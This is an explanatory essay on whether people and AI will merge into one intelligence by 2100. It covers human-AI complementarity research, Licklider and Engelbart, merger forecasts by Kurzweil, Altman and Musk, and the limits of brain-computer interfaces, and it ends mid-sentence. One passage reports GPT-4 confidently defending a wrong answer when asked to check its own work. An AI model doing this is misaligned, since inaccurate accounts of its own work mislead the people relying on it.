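# Whether people and AI will merge into one intelligence by 2100 or keep separate, complementary roles

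## What does it mean for people and AI to merge rather than work together?

In debates about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), merging means that a person and a machine become one reasoner. Some forecasters expect this to happen within this century. Others expect people and AI systems to stay separate and share the work, and still others expect machines to do nearly all the thinking alone. People also use the word loosely for brain implants, heavy use of chatbots, and even office software. The strict sense is more useful. In that sense, a person and a machine have merged when nobody could identify separate human and machine judgments to compare. As long as separate judgments exist, they are working together, however closely.

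Comparing a person's judgment with an AI's matters because the two can disagree, and a disagreement is a sign that at least one of them has made a mistake. A merged intelligence could still have doubts, but there would be no second party to raise them.

### A scale of closeness

Between a pocket calculator and a shared mind lie several arrangements that are easy to confuse. Six steps keep them apart.

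1. Using a tool. A shopper adds up a bill on a calculator, and decides both what to add and what to do with the total.
2. Consulting an adviser. A driver looks at the route that a navigation app recommends, then takes it or ignores it.
3. Working as a team with divided tasks. Someone planning a holiday leaves the flight search to an AI system and chooses the hotels herself.
4. Constant back-and-forth. A best man drafts a wedding speech with a chatbot, reworking each version from the last, until he cannot remember which of the jokes were his.
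5. A two-way brain-computer interface. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. No everyday case of the two-way kind exists for thinking, but one can picture a party guest who gropes for a name and has it supplied by a device, with nothing typed or spoken.
6. A single mind. The familiar example is an ordinary person. The brain has two halves, and nobody asks which of them decided to cross the road.

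When AI acts as an adviser, the final answer is always either the person's or the machine's. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) calls this arrangement reliance, and contrasts it with exchanges in which both sides revise their views and can reach an answer that neither first proposed. For instance, a person and a machine with different estimates of a house price might settle on the average.

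Some people already work in the middle of the scale. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, asked 244 consultants to use the AI model GPT-4 to choose a brand to recommend and defend the choice in a memo to a chief executive. (The consultants came from the Boston Consulting Group, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*.) Nobody told them how to use the model. The researchers analyzed nearly 5,000 exchanges and found that 14% of the consultants had worked as "centaurs", who kept control of the problem and gave the AI selected subtasks. Another 60% were "cyborgs", who went back and forth with it at every stage until the boundary between their thinking and the machine's blurred. The remaining 27% handed over the whole job and accepted the result with few or no changes.

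Those last consultants depended on the AI most, but it would be odd to say they had come closest to merging with it, because they had mostly stopped contributing their own judgment. The cyborgs, who worked more closely with the AI than the centaurs did, picked the right brand less often. Some of them asked the AI to check its own work and then believed its confident defence of a wrong answer. The consultants chose their own styles, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. The study also used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

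Even the cyborgs were far from forming a single mind with the model. They had trouble telling their own contributions from the model's, but the log of each session still recorded which words the consultant had typed and which the model had produced. An implant could make communication faster and more private without changing that, just as a better telephone line does not turn two callers into one. Whether any connection could merge a person and an AI depends on what makes a mind one mind, which philosophers dispute.

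### Doing better than before, and doing better than either

Claims that people and AI "work better together" conflate two ideas. Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than alone, while complementarity means that the two together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls complementarity "synergy" and illustrates the difference with accuracy figures from an experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023).

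| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the reviews, help from the AI raised people's scores by 14 percentage points. This was augmentation but not complementarity, because the AI alone would have scored four points higher than the pair. A company that only compared its staff's scores before and after would see only the gain. On the birds, the pair achieved both augmentation and complementarity, scoring 17 points higher than the AI and nine points higher than unaided people.

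Cabrera and colleagues ran a small experiment with 225 online workers across three tasks (the third used satellite images). Each condition had 25 people, and each person labelled 30 items. Workers who had the AI's help were told it was 90% accurate, although a third of the items came from groups on which it did markedly worse. The figures illustrate what the two words mean, but it would be rash to draw general conclusions about reviews or birds from them.

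The definitions also have a compact form. Let L stand for the error of each party on the same set of cases. Augmentation requires

L(pair) < L(person),

while complementarity, as Ferrario and colleagues define it, requires

L(pair) < min{L(person), L(AI)}.

For the reviews, the person's error rate is 45%, the AI's is 27% and the pair's is 31%. The pair does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, so it passes the easier test and fails the harder one. For the birds, the pair passes both tests, with an error rate of 10% compared with 19% and 27% for the two working separately.

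This definition is only relative, so an incompetent person and a bad AI system can achieve complementarity by being slightly less wrong together than either is alone. It also can only be applied when the true answers are known, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to trust the AI system about the patient in front of her. Working out when the stricter inequality can hold takes further mathematics.

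Two of the formula's three terms require testing the person alone and the AI alone. If the two merged into one reasoner, those separate tests would be impossible. Researchers could still check whether merging had helped by comparing the merged reasoner with the person's old scores or with a similar AI system that had stayed separate, but they could no longer ask whether the person and the AI complemented each other, since the two would not be distinct partners.

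Many studies still cannot detect complementarity because they never test the AI by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to gather 1,955 comparisons between people with generative AI and people without it. Only 171 of these also measured the AI alone. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by about half a standard deviation, but in the 171 comparisons, the pairs did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. The average result is therefore closer to the hotel review example than to the bird example.

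Augmentation is still worth measuring because, as Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024, a decision sometimes can't be left to a machine for legal, ethical or safety reasons. In those cases, the practical comparison is between a person with AI help and a person without it.

### Licklider's partner and Engelbart's clerk

Merging with computers and working alongside them were both ideals before the technology existed to test either. J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) models the partnership between people and computers on the fig tree and its insect. Only one species of insect pollinates the tree, and its larvae live and feed inside the tree's ovary. The two depend on each other completely but remain separate organisms.

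Licklider, an American psychologist, wanted such a partner for a practical reason. In 1957 he recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He hunted for information, plotted graphs, and spent hours making six sets of measurements comparable, after which he could compare them in seconds. He had studied only himself, as he admitted, but the results suggested to him how to divide the labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run the simulations and draw the graphs.

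Licklider expected that in many operations the contributions of person and computer would blend so thoroughly that an analyst would struggle to separate them. If both recalled relevant precedents, and the computer then suggested the course of action that the person already favoured, it would be hard to say whose decision it was. His partnership therefore falls somewhere between divided tasks and constant back-and-forth. The equipment he listed was a shared drawing surface, a wall display and speech recognition, none of it implanted in the brain.

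Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He conceded to the enthusiasts for artificial intelligence that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and argued for partnership in the time before that. A study group on Air Force research had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left fifteen to use it, but he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

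In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. His example is an architect who works at a large screen with a computer as his "clerk". The architect thinks up the layouts, and the computer draws the hillside in perspective, fetches catalogue data, and works out that one window will cause glare on the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

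Engelbart counted language, working methods and training, as well as computers, among the means of augmentation. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. His writing was slower and less precise, and it had to be larger when he hurried. He suggested that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept different records and probably had different ideas.

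Engelbart also treated the trained person and the tools as one system, and held that the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system while the person's native intelligence stayed the same. He still divided that system into a human domain and an artifact domain, which meet at an interface such as fingers on typewriter keys, so his theory falls short of merging. The person can learn about the world only through limited senses and act on it only through limited muscles. Brain-computer interfaces are an attempt to bypass those limits, whereas Engelbart's report aimed to make better use of the senses and muscles people already have.

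*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a preprint review, traces sixty years of argument back to these two texts, with Licklider on the side of AI as colleague and Engelbart on the side of AI as tool. Tong presents the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman as Engelbart's modern successor. Shneiderman wants designers to stop thinking of AI as an autonomous teammate and build "supertools" that combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control. The contrast is helpful but a little too neat, because Tong describes Licklider's partnership as co-equal. Licklider kept goals and evaluation for people, at least in the early years, and expected the computer to have a clearly secondary role in diagnosis and pattern-matching. Tong goes further than either Licklider or Engelbart, concluding that lasting gains will come when AI works as an internalised component of a person's thinking,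 so that the two form a "unitary" agency.

### Structured and intuitive reasoning

Engelbart wanted people to use hunches and a feel for the situation together with notation and formal methods. Much of the case for keeping people and machines distinct depends on a similar distinction between intuitive and structured reasoning. Intuitive reasoning reaches a conclusion by quickly recognizing patterns, without steps the reasoner can state, while structured reasoning follows explicit steps or rules that someone else can check.

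Two of his illustrations fit the pair well. A man lets a door swing shut behind him, suddenly pictures the person following with hot coffee and sticky pastries, and puts out an arm to stop it. He could not have written down how he reached that decision. A shepherd with twenty-seven sheep, by contrast, remembers one number and counts. Anybody can recount the flock and find any mistake, which would be much harder if the shepherd had to remember every animal's face.

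Either people or machines can do the structured reasoning, and the same is true of the intuitive reasoning. In 1960 it was roughly fair to assign the structured kind to machines and the intuitive kind to people, since Licklider could point to a program that proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students. But an image classifier that labels birds reasons intuitively by the definition above because, as Cabrera and colleagues point out, people often cannot see how or why such a model arrived at its output. A person who checks the label against a field guide, feature by feature, is then doing the structured reasoning.

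### Three answers and a distant date

On the merger view, people and AI will become single reasoners, either through implants or through a dependence so deep that no separate human judgment survives. On the partnership view, they will stay distinct and do better that way because they can divide the work and check each other. On the machines-alone view, AI will eventually stop needing the human contribution, so partnership will be temporary. Tong's idea of unitary agency fits the merger view, and Shneiderman's idea of a supertool fits the partnership view. Licklider wrote the classic statement of partnership, but his long-run prediction fits the machines-alone view.

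The year 2100 is hard for all of them to forecast. It is 74 years after 2026, which is longer than the time since *Man-Computer Symbiosis* was published in 1960. Licklider was as well placed as anyone to judge the future of computing, yet he estimated that the age of partnership would last 15 years and added that it might be 10 or 500. People and computers are still working together after about four times his 15 years, which is well short of 500. Shorter forecasts also shifted. He reported that two or three years before he wrote, computer recognition of a sizeable spoken vocabulary had seemed ten or fifteen years away, and that the estimate had since dropped to perhaps five.

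The 2100 deadline also affects the three forecasts differently. The machines-alone forecast would come true whether machines overtook the human contribution in 2040 or in 2090. A merger could also happen at any point before the deadline, though it needs technology that does not exist. Partnership must survive every improvement in AI for three-quarters of a century. A forecaster who predicts a merger without saying which step of the scale would count could claim success today by citing a consultant who lost track of which ideas were hers.

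## Who expects a merger, by when and for what reasons?

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil makes one of the most specific forecasts of a merger in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He expects AI to match people's language and common sense by 2029. He predicts that in the 2030s, technology will link the upper ranges of the neocortex (the outer part of the brain, which handles abstract thought) to computers in the cloud. By 2045, he expects the combined mind to be millions of times more powerful than a brain alone, a change he calls the Singularity.

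In Kurzweil's forecast, the computers would act as extra layers of the person's own brain, so there would be no separate machine to consult. That puts the forecast on the last step of the scale, a single mind. But the human share of that mind might be very small, because Kurzweil expects the nonbiological part to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by the time the link exists. It is unclear how much the biological part would still decide.

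Ray Kurzweil's predicted date for the link between people and AI has not changed in more than a decade. In an interview for Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he said it would come in the 2030s, through devices the size of blood cells. He named the same decade in a 2025 lecture but described the devices as "the size of molecules", according to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025). A blood cell is thousands of times wider than a small molecule, so these are different engineering projects. Nobody has built either device, and The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, a review of his book, points out that the means of delivery doesn't exist yet.

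### Altman, Musk and Merge Labs

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the word more loosely in *The Merge* (2017). He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley fell between 2025 and 2075 for the year in which people and machines would merge or, failing that, in which AI or a genetically enhanced species would surpass ordinary people. A machine takeover in 2050 would therefore fit the range as well as a merger would. Altman himself thought the merger would probably happen sooner than most people expected.

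He also claimed that the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines determine what they think. He wrote that it could take the form of electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. Of these, only the electrodes might be a merger in the strict sense. In the same essay, Altman described becoming addicted to the internet and trying hard to resist it, which he could do only because his judgment was still separate from the algorithm. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, replied that the process had not started.

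Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), suggests that high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces might exist by 2035, and adds that "the merge happens slowly". In July 2026 he said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He meant AI that surpasses people, whereas Kurzweil's Singularity is the union of people and AI, so the remark does not mean that Altman expects the merger sooner.

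Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, argues that people must merge with AI to stay relevant. He expects biological intelligence to make up less than 1% of all intelligence on Earth before long, according to *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026). He thinks implants would help because people pass information to computers too slowly.

Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, a rival to Neuralink. Merge Labs announced $252 million of funding in January 2026. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI said only that it was participating in the round. Dazed relayed a report that OpenAI had made the largest single investment, but neither OpenAI nor Merge Labs has published the amount.

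Merge Labs says it is developing interfaces that connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes". Its founders explained the idea in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. The electrodes in today's most ambitious implants go only a few millimetres into the brain and pick up only nearby neurons. Ultrasound can travel through many centimetres of tissue and show details about a tenth of a millimetre across, which is too coarse to pick out most single neurons. The company therefore hopes to put proteins into neurons to make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. An early device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one outside the head.

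Merge Labs has not explained how the proteins would get into the brain. Core Memory's reporter presumes that the company would use gene therapy, and notes that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. Making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, if not far more. Merge Labs plans to start with medical trials and move to the general public later. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take "many years".

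Even a working interface would not necessarily merge a person with AI. OpenAI expects these interfaces to rely on AI that interprets a person's intent from limited and noisy signals. That AI can guess wrong, as autocorrect sometimes does. If the person can notice the mistake, the person and the AI are still making separate judgments.

Kurzweil also has a stake in the devices. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up. According to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026), the company plans for users to inhale nanoparticles through the nose, which a cap with magnetic coils would use to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The cap shown at the announcement was a non-working mock-up, and the company is still experimenting on mice.

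All three men help run or advise companies that would profit if the public believed them. This financial interest is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't explain where the beliefs came from. Kurzweil published the 2045 date in 2005, two decades before he joined Subsense, and Altman wrote his essay about eight years before Merge Labs announced its funding. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Altman would not be investing in Merge Labs himself.

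### Does cheaper computing lead to a merger?

Kurzweil's main argument is an extrapolation. He holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance makes the next one easier to design, and he calls this the law of accelerating returns. By his figures, the amount of computing that a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months. Over t years it therefore grows by a factor of

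2^(12t/16) = 2^(0.75t).

The formula gives about an 11,600-fold increase in computing per dollar from 2005 to 2023, close to the 11,200-fold increase he reports. If the trend continued to 2045, a dollar would then buy about 93,000 times as much computing as in 2023.

This gives a date for very cheap computing. Predicting when a merger will happen also requires assuming that brain interfaces will improve along a similar curve, which Kurzweil's own account of the law gives some reason to doubt. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) restricts the law to information technologies. He wrote that men's razors had gone from one blade to two to four, but that this was no reason to expect eight, because a razor is not an information technology.

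The software that interprets signals from a brain interface should improve as computing gets cheaper. Cheaper computing does less to make implanting the device safe, since electrodes can do more damage the deeper they go, and scarring then weakens the signal. Kurzweil argues that medicine has become an information technology, and the cost of sequencing a human genome, which has fallen by about 99.997%, gives him some support. But sequencing is done outside the body, while an implant has to work inside people, and it takes ten years to learn what ten years with an implant does to them. Kurzweil expects simulated "digital trials" to replace human ones, and his timetable depends heavily on this. A simulation that could stand in for patients would require a far better understanding of the brain than anyone has now.

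In his version of the argument, Altman mistakes ordinary exponential growth for double exponential growth. He observed that computer hardware and the number of people working on AI were both growing exponentially, and warned that "double exponential functions get away from you fast". But if two quantities each double every year, their product quadruples every year, which is still ordinary exponential growth, only faster. In a double exponential, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. That might happen if AI sped up its own development, and Altman did mention AI helping to design better chips, but this would need separate evidence. Kurzweil also described the growth of computing as "doubly exponential" in 2010, but his 2024 graph shows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is how ordinary exponential growth looks.

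### Kurzweil's earlier predictions

The Irish Times' *Nanobots will live in our brains in the 2030s, says Google boss* puts the accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions at 86%, a score Kurzweil gave himself. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct". He counted three as wrong.

Kurzweil graded his own predictions generously. For instance, he had predicted that computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted this as true because people carried devices in their shirt pockets and wore iPods as pins. He counted some predictions that came true late as essentially correct because, he argued, they were for decades and not single years. Even the number of predictions is debatable. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces a self-assessment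 that counts 108 from the same book, and describes scoring them as "a difficult and contentious exercise".

Other people scored his predictions for 2019, with very different results. Slashdot reports that the assessors judged 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. The gap between the two scores may partly reflect who did the scoring, but predicting twenty years ahead is also harder than predicting ten. Several of the failures concerned virtual reality. For example, he had expected a fully convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available to buy by 2019. These failures are relevant to brain interfaces because virtual reality also had to work with the human nervous system, and faster chips were not enough.

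None of the dates he has given for brain interfaces has arrived yet. The earliest is about 2034, since he said in 2024 that within about a decade simple interfaces would affect daily life as much as smartphones do. That prediction will probably fail, because with eight years left Neuralink's only users are patients (roughly a dozen, by Oreskovic's count), and neither Merge Labs nor Subsense has a product.

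His forecast for AI has held up much better. In 1999 he first predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that nobody could tell its written conversation from a person's. That date now looks close to what many forecasters expect. His record therefore supports his date for human-level AI more than his date for merging with it.

### Would merging make people safer?

In 2017 Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species will end up in conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He thought it would be better for people and AI to form one team whose members care about each other's well-being.

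This assumes that connecting people to AI would give them the same aims. People belong to one species, and often to one country, and they still fight wars over who should run it. Hudson noticed a further assumption, that "the machines will want to bring us with them". If they do, the conflict Altman fears is already much less likely, but if they don't, giving them direct access to people's brains is dangerous. In his 2025 essay, Altman complained that social media algorithms exploit something in the brain that overrides people's long-term preferences. An algorithm that can do this through a phone might do it better through an implant.

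Altman's plan in 2025 was to solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligent AI cheap and widely available. Solving alignment means guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. If that succeeds, people no longer need to merge with AI to be safe from it.

Nearly everybody would also have to take part in a merger. Altman now expects "at least some people" to plug in while many others live much as before. That would create two groups with very different abilities, and his warning about rival species would apply to them.

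A more modest safety argument avoids some of these problems. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* doubts that people can keep their collective grasp on the world without a closer fusion with machines. On this view, interfaces might help people understand AI well enough to supervise it, even if its aims differed from theirs. The interfaces would have to arrive in time, and enhanced people might still fail to keep up.

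### Which will come first?

To help with safety, interfaces would have to arrive before AI outgrows human control, or at about the same time. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, listed October 2032 as the date for the first general AI system, based on about 1,900 forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported much later dates from a panel of experts and from superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. It also used a stricter standard, requiring an AI system to outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

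| Event | Expected date | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | Metaculus |
| AI passes the Turing test | by 2029 | Kurzweil |
| First general AI system | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| High-bandwidth brain interfaces | perhaps by 2035 | Altman |
| Neocortex linked to the cloud | 2030s | Kurzweil |
| Full merger | 2045 | Kurzweil |
| General AI, on the stricter definition | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) | Forecasting Research Institute |

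By Kurzweil's dates, people would live alongside AI of at least human level for about sixteen years before fully merging with it. He expects AI to be improving itself during the 2030s, so the period when the safety argument matters most would come before the full merger. Partial links between people and AI might exist by then, but the first would probably be crude.

Kurzweil's merger depends on rapid progress in AI during the 2030s, and OpenAI expects AI to speed up the research at Merge Labs. If general AI takes until 2050, the interfaces will probably be late as well, so it would be a mistake to combine Kurzweil's date of 2045 with the Forecasting Research Institute's later dates for general AI and conclude that the merger will come first. The institute's dates also apply only if general AI arrives before 2100. Its panel's median estimate is an 80% chance that most panellists will agree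 it has arrived by then.

No comparable expert survey or well-used prediction market seems to exist for brain interfaces in healthy people. The interface dates in the table come from two men, a co-founder of a company that is trying to build the devices and an adviser to such a company.

### Would people who refused fall behind?

The competitive argument for merging is that people may have to do it to keep up, whether or not it is safe or pleasant. Torres, a philosopher who opposes the project, quotes Kurzweil's warning that anyone who chooses not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that entrepreneurs and investors across Silicon Valley expect AI to make people willing to augment their brains, and perhaps compel them to.

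Smartphones show that this kind of pressure is real. Most governments never ordered people to buy one, but someone without one can now struggle to pay for parking. Still, demand alone cannot produce a technology. For example, people have wanted a cure for baldness for centuries and still don't have one.

If the devices did exist, the fair comparison would be between a person with an implant and a person who uses the same AI through a screen. Kurzweil says smartphones slow down people's access to AI. An implant might save a lot of time on some tasks, but it would save very little on others. A lawyer who needs an hour to decide whether she agrees with an AI's draft contract gains almost nothing by receiving it a few seconds sooner.

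Many people could also remain unmerged despite competition. Torres expects a wealthy elite to merge and leave the rest behind. Governments could restrict enhancement, much as sports authorities ban drugs that athletes have a strong incentive to take.

People with implants would have to compete with AI systems as well as with each other. The human-AI pairs that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed tended to do worse than the better of the two working alone, though a faster connection might change that. If it didn't, an employer who cared only about performance would give the AI any task it did better than the person and save the cost of the implant.

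## How much information can pass between a brain and a machine?

Elon Musk thinks the main obstacle to merging with AI is the speed of the connection. In 2018 he said Neuralink's long-term purpose was to make people "symbiotic with AI", and that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow. Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry each second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes the remark and calls the belief behind it "the Musk illusion".

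Musk argues that people think much faster than they can type or talk, so a direct link to a computer would let them communicate thoughts that are now held up. Engineers have made real progress on the link, but it is much less certain that typing and speech are holding thoughts up.

### From a brain signal to a word

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses, which a nearby electrode can detect. Most implants that restore communication record from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. In a paralysed person, the motor cortex still produces commands, but they no longer reach the muscles properly. The implants therefore read attempted movements, including those of the mouth and tongue, rather than thoughts in general.

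The best results so far come from Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. HeadTopics' *Un interface cerveau-ordinateur permet à un patient* describes how his brain-computer interface works.

1. Harrell tries to say a sentence, although he can't pronounce it clearly.
2. In his left motor cortex, 256 electrodes record the activity of nearby neurons.
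3. An AI program works out which speech sounds he was attempting.
4. Software assembles the sounds into words and shows them on a screen.
5. Harrell reads the sentence, corrects it if necessary, and sends it as a message or has a synthetic version of his old voice read it aloud.

The program looks for sounds because there are far fewer sounds than words. An earlier system of the same kind distinguished 39 sounds and could build any of 125,000 words from them. A language model chose between similar candidates, much as autocorrect does.

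Moving a cursor is simpler. The user tries to move a hand, and the software converts the resulting brain signals into a direction and a speed. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles Neuralink's own publications, reports that after a few minutes users stop thinking about their hand and the cursor goes where they want.

Some methods avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue. Synchron, a rival of Neuralink, makes a mesh tube that resembles a heart stent and carries 16 electrodes. Doctors thread it through the jugular vein to a large vein beside the motor cortex, where it expands against the vein's wall. Software turns the signals from attempted movements into clicks or simple commands. Doctors don't have to open the skull, but the signal blends the activity of many neurons, so it contains less detail than one recorded by electrodes in the tissue.

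Ultrasound is usually even more indirect. Active neurons need oxygen, so more blood flows to them. A probe sends sound waves into the brain, the moving blood changes the echoes, and a computer learns which patterns of blood flow come before which movements. Researchers have used this method to predict monkeys' eye and hand movements. But blood flow takes a second or more to respond, and a speaker makes several sounds in that time. Merge Labs hopes its proteins will make the neurons' own activity easier to detect.

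Detailed brain recordings matter even when the message is short. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, another implant company, compares the problem to a speed camera. A number plate has only a few characters, but the camera needs a sharp picture to read them. Devices that record the least detail are slow. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* puts a headband device at 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, compared with about 5 or 6 for an ordinary mouse.

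### What patients have achieved

In 2023, a Stanford team led by Frank Willett decoded the attempted speech of Pat Bennett, a 68-year-old woman with ALS, at 62 words per minute. She trained the software by repeating sentences in about 25 sessions of roughly four hours each, according to UA.News' *Brain implant helped woman communicate 62 words per minute*. The system got 9.1% of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

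Another team reached 78 words per minute in the same year with a grid of electrodes on the surface of the brain. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* gives the system's error rate as 25%, and *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives its vocabulary as 1,024 words. In 2024, with Harrell as their participant, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, cut the error rate to 2.5% with the full 125,000-word vocabulary.

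Harrell has since used an improved system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that he produced 1,960,163 words, at an average of 56 per minute, and kept a full-time job. When researchers asked him to say words shown on a screen, the system got more than 99% of them right. He marked 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct.

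Harrell's sentences averaged about 11 words, so if each word has a 1% chance of being wrong, about one sentence in ten will contain a mistake. His own standard, "mostly correct", was looser than requiring every word to be right, so ordinary conversation was probably harder for the system than the tests were.

His figures are also relevant to Musk's argument. At 56 words per minute, nearly two million words take about 580 hours to say, which is 15% of the time he spent using the device. He was presumably listening, thinking or using the cursor for the rest. Even an infinitely fast speech channel could have saved him at most that 15%.

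| System | People | Words per minute | Words wrong | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett's team, 2023 | 1 | 62 | 23.8% | Published study |
| Surface grid, 2023 | 1 | 78 | 25% | Published study |
| Card's team, 2024 | 1 | about 32 | 2.5% | Published study |
| Harrell at home, 2026 | 1 | 56 | under 1% in prompted tests | Published study |
| Finger typing, 2026 | 2 | 22 and 9 | 1.6% for the faster user | Published study |
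| Neuralink typing, 2026 | not given | up to 40 | not given | Company |

The finger-typing system gives each key on a standard keyboard its own attempted finger movement. Each of the ten fingers can stretch up, press down or curl, which allows 30 symbols, enough for the alphabet, a space and some punctuation. The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type* reports speeds of 110 and 47 characters per minute for its two users. The faster user needed as few as 30 sentences to get the system running, far less than Bennett's hundred hours.

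Neuralink has more patients than any of these studies but has published less about them. It had 21 participants by late January 2026. In November it claimed more than 30, well above the dozen or so Oreskovic had counted in September. It also announced that month that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the late-stage trial a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that this allows Neuralink to test the implant, not to market it.

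Neuralink says it has recorded no serious harm from the device. Some of the electrode threads pulled back in its first patient, but the company says that after it made changes, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20. In March 2026, Kenneth Shock, a patient in its speech trial, demonstrated silent speech, but Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that no peer-reviewed accuracy figures have appeared. These claims may all be true, but the company chose which ones to make, and outsiders can't yet check how typical its best users are.

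Synchron implanted its device in ten people in its first two trials, four in Australia and six in the United States. The participants could select items on a screen and send messages, though much more slowly than Harrell can speak.

### Why writing into the brain is harder

None of these speech systems sends anything back into the brain. Harrell learns how the computer decoded his signals by looking at a screen or listening. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* reports that one newer system turns attempted speech into sound in less than a hundredth of a second, so users can adjust their voice as they go, though they still hear the sound through their ears.

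Writing information into the brain is harder than reading it out. A device that reads can use a rough sample of the activity, because the software only has to work out the right word and a language model can fill the gaps. A device that writes has to create a pattern of activity that is meaningful to the brain, which is difficult because current from an electrode spreads to many neurons at once, including neighbours that do different jobs.

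Attempts to restore sight show how hard it is to pass information from a machine to the brain. In some kinds of blindness the light-sensitive cells die but the optic nerve survives, so surgeons have implanted electrodes in the eye and fed them signals from a camera. Zheng and Meister reported in 2024 that after decades of work all the patients were still legally blind. That assessment now looks a little too harsh, because in a trial published in 2025 a newer retinal implant called PRIMA let many people with macular degeneration read letters again, using glasses that magnify the image. The trial was a success, though the patients' sight was still far from normal. Neuralink is further from restoring sight. It has put an implant in a blind cat called Kaya, and Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists its human vision trial as "upcoming".

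Hearing is the main exception. Cochlear implants turn sound into electrical pulses that stimulate the auditory nerve, and more than a million people have received one. They work partly because the inner ear arranges pitches in order from high to low, so engineers know roughly which pitches each electrode should convey. Researchers have no similar map for complex ideas, such as inflation or the plot of *Hamlet*.

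Copying skills between brains poses a further problem. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) considers a device that copies a pianist's brain activity into another person. That activity is suited to the pianist's body, but it would have to work with the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes. Brain stimulation might still help people learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether facts could be put into a brain directly, which matters more for merging with AI than transferring skills does, but no experiment has come close to doing this.

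### Counting the bits

Engineers measure information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. English text contains less information than its length suggests because so much of it is predictable: after "Merry Chris", the next four letters tell the reader almost nothing. Zheng and Meister use a figure of about one bit per character. With five characters to a word, the rate in bits per second is

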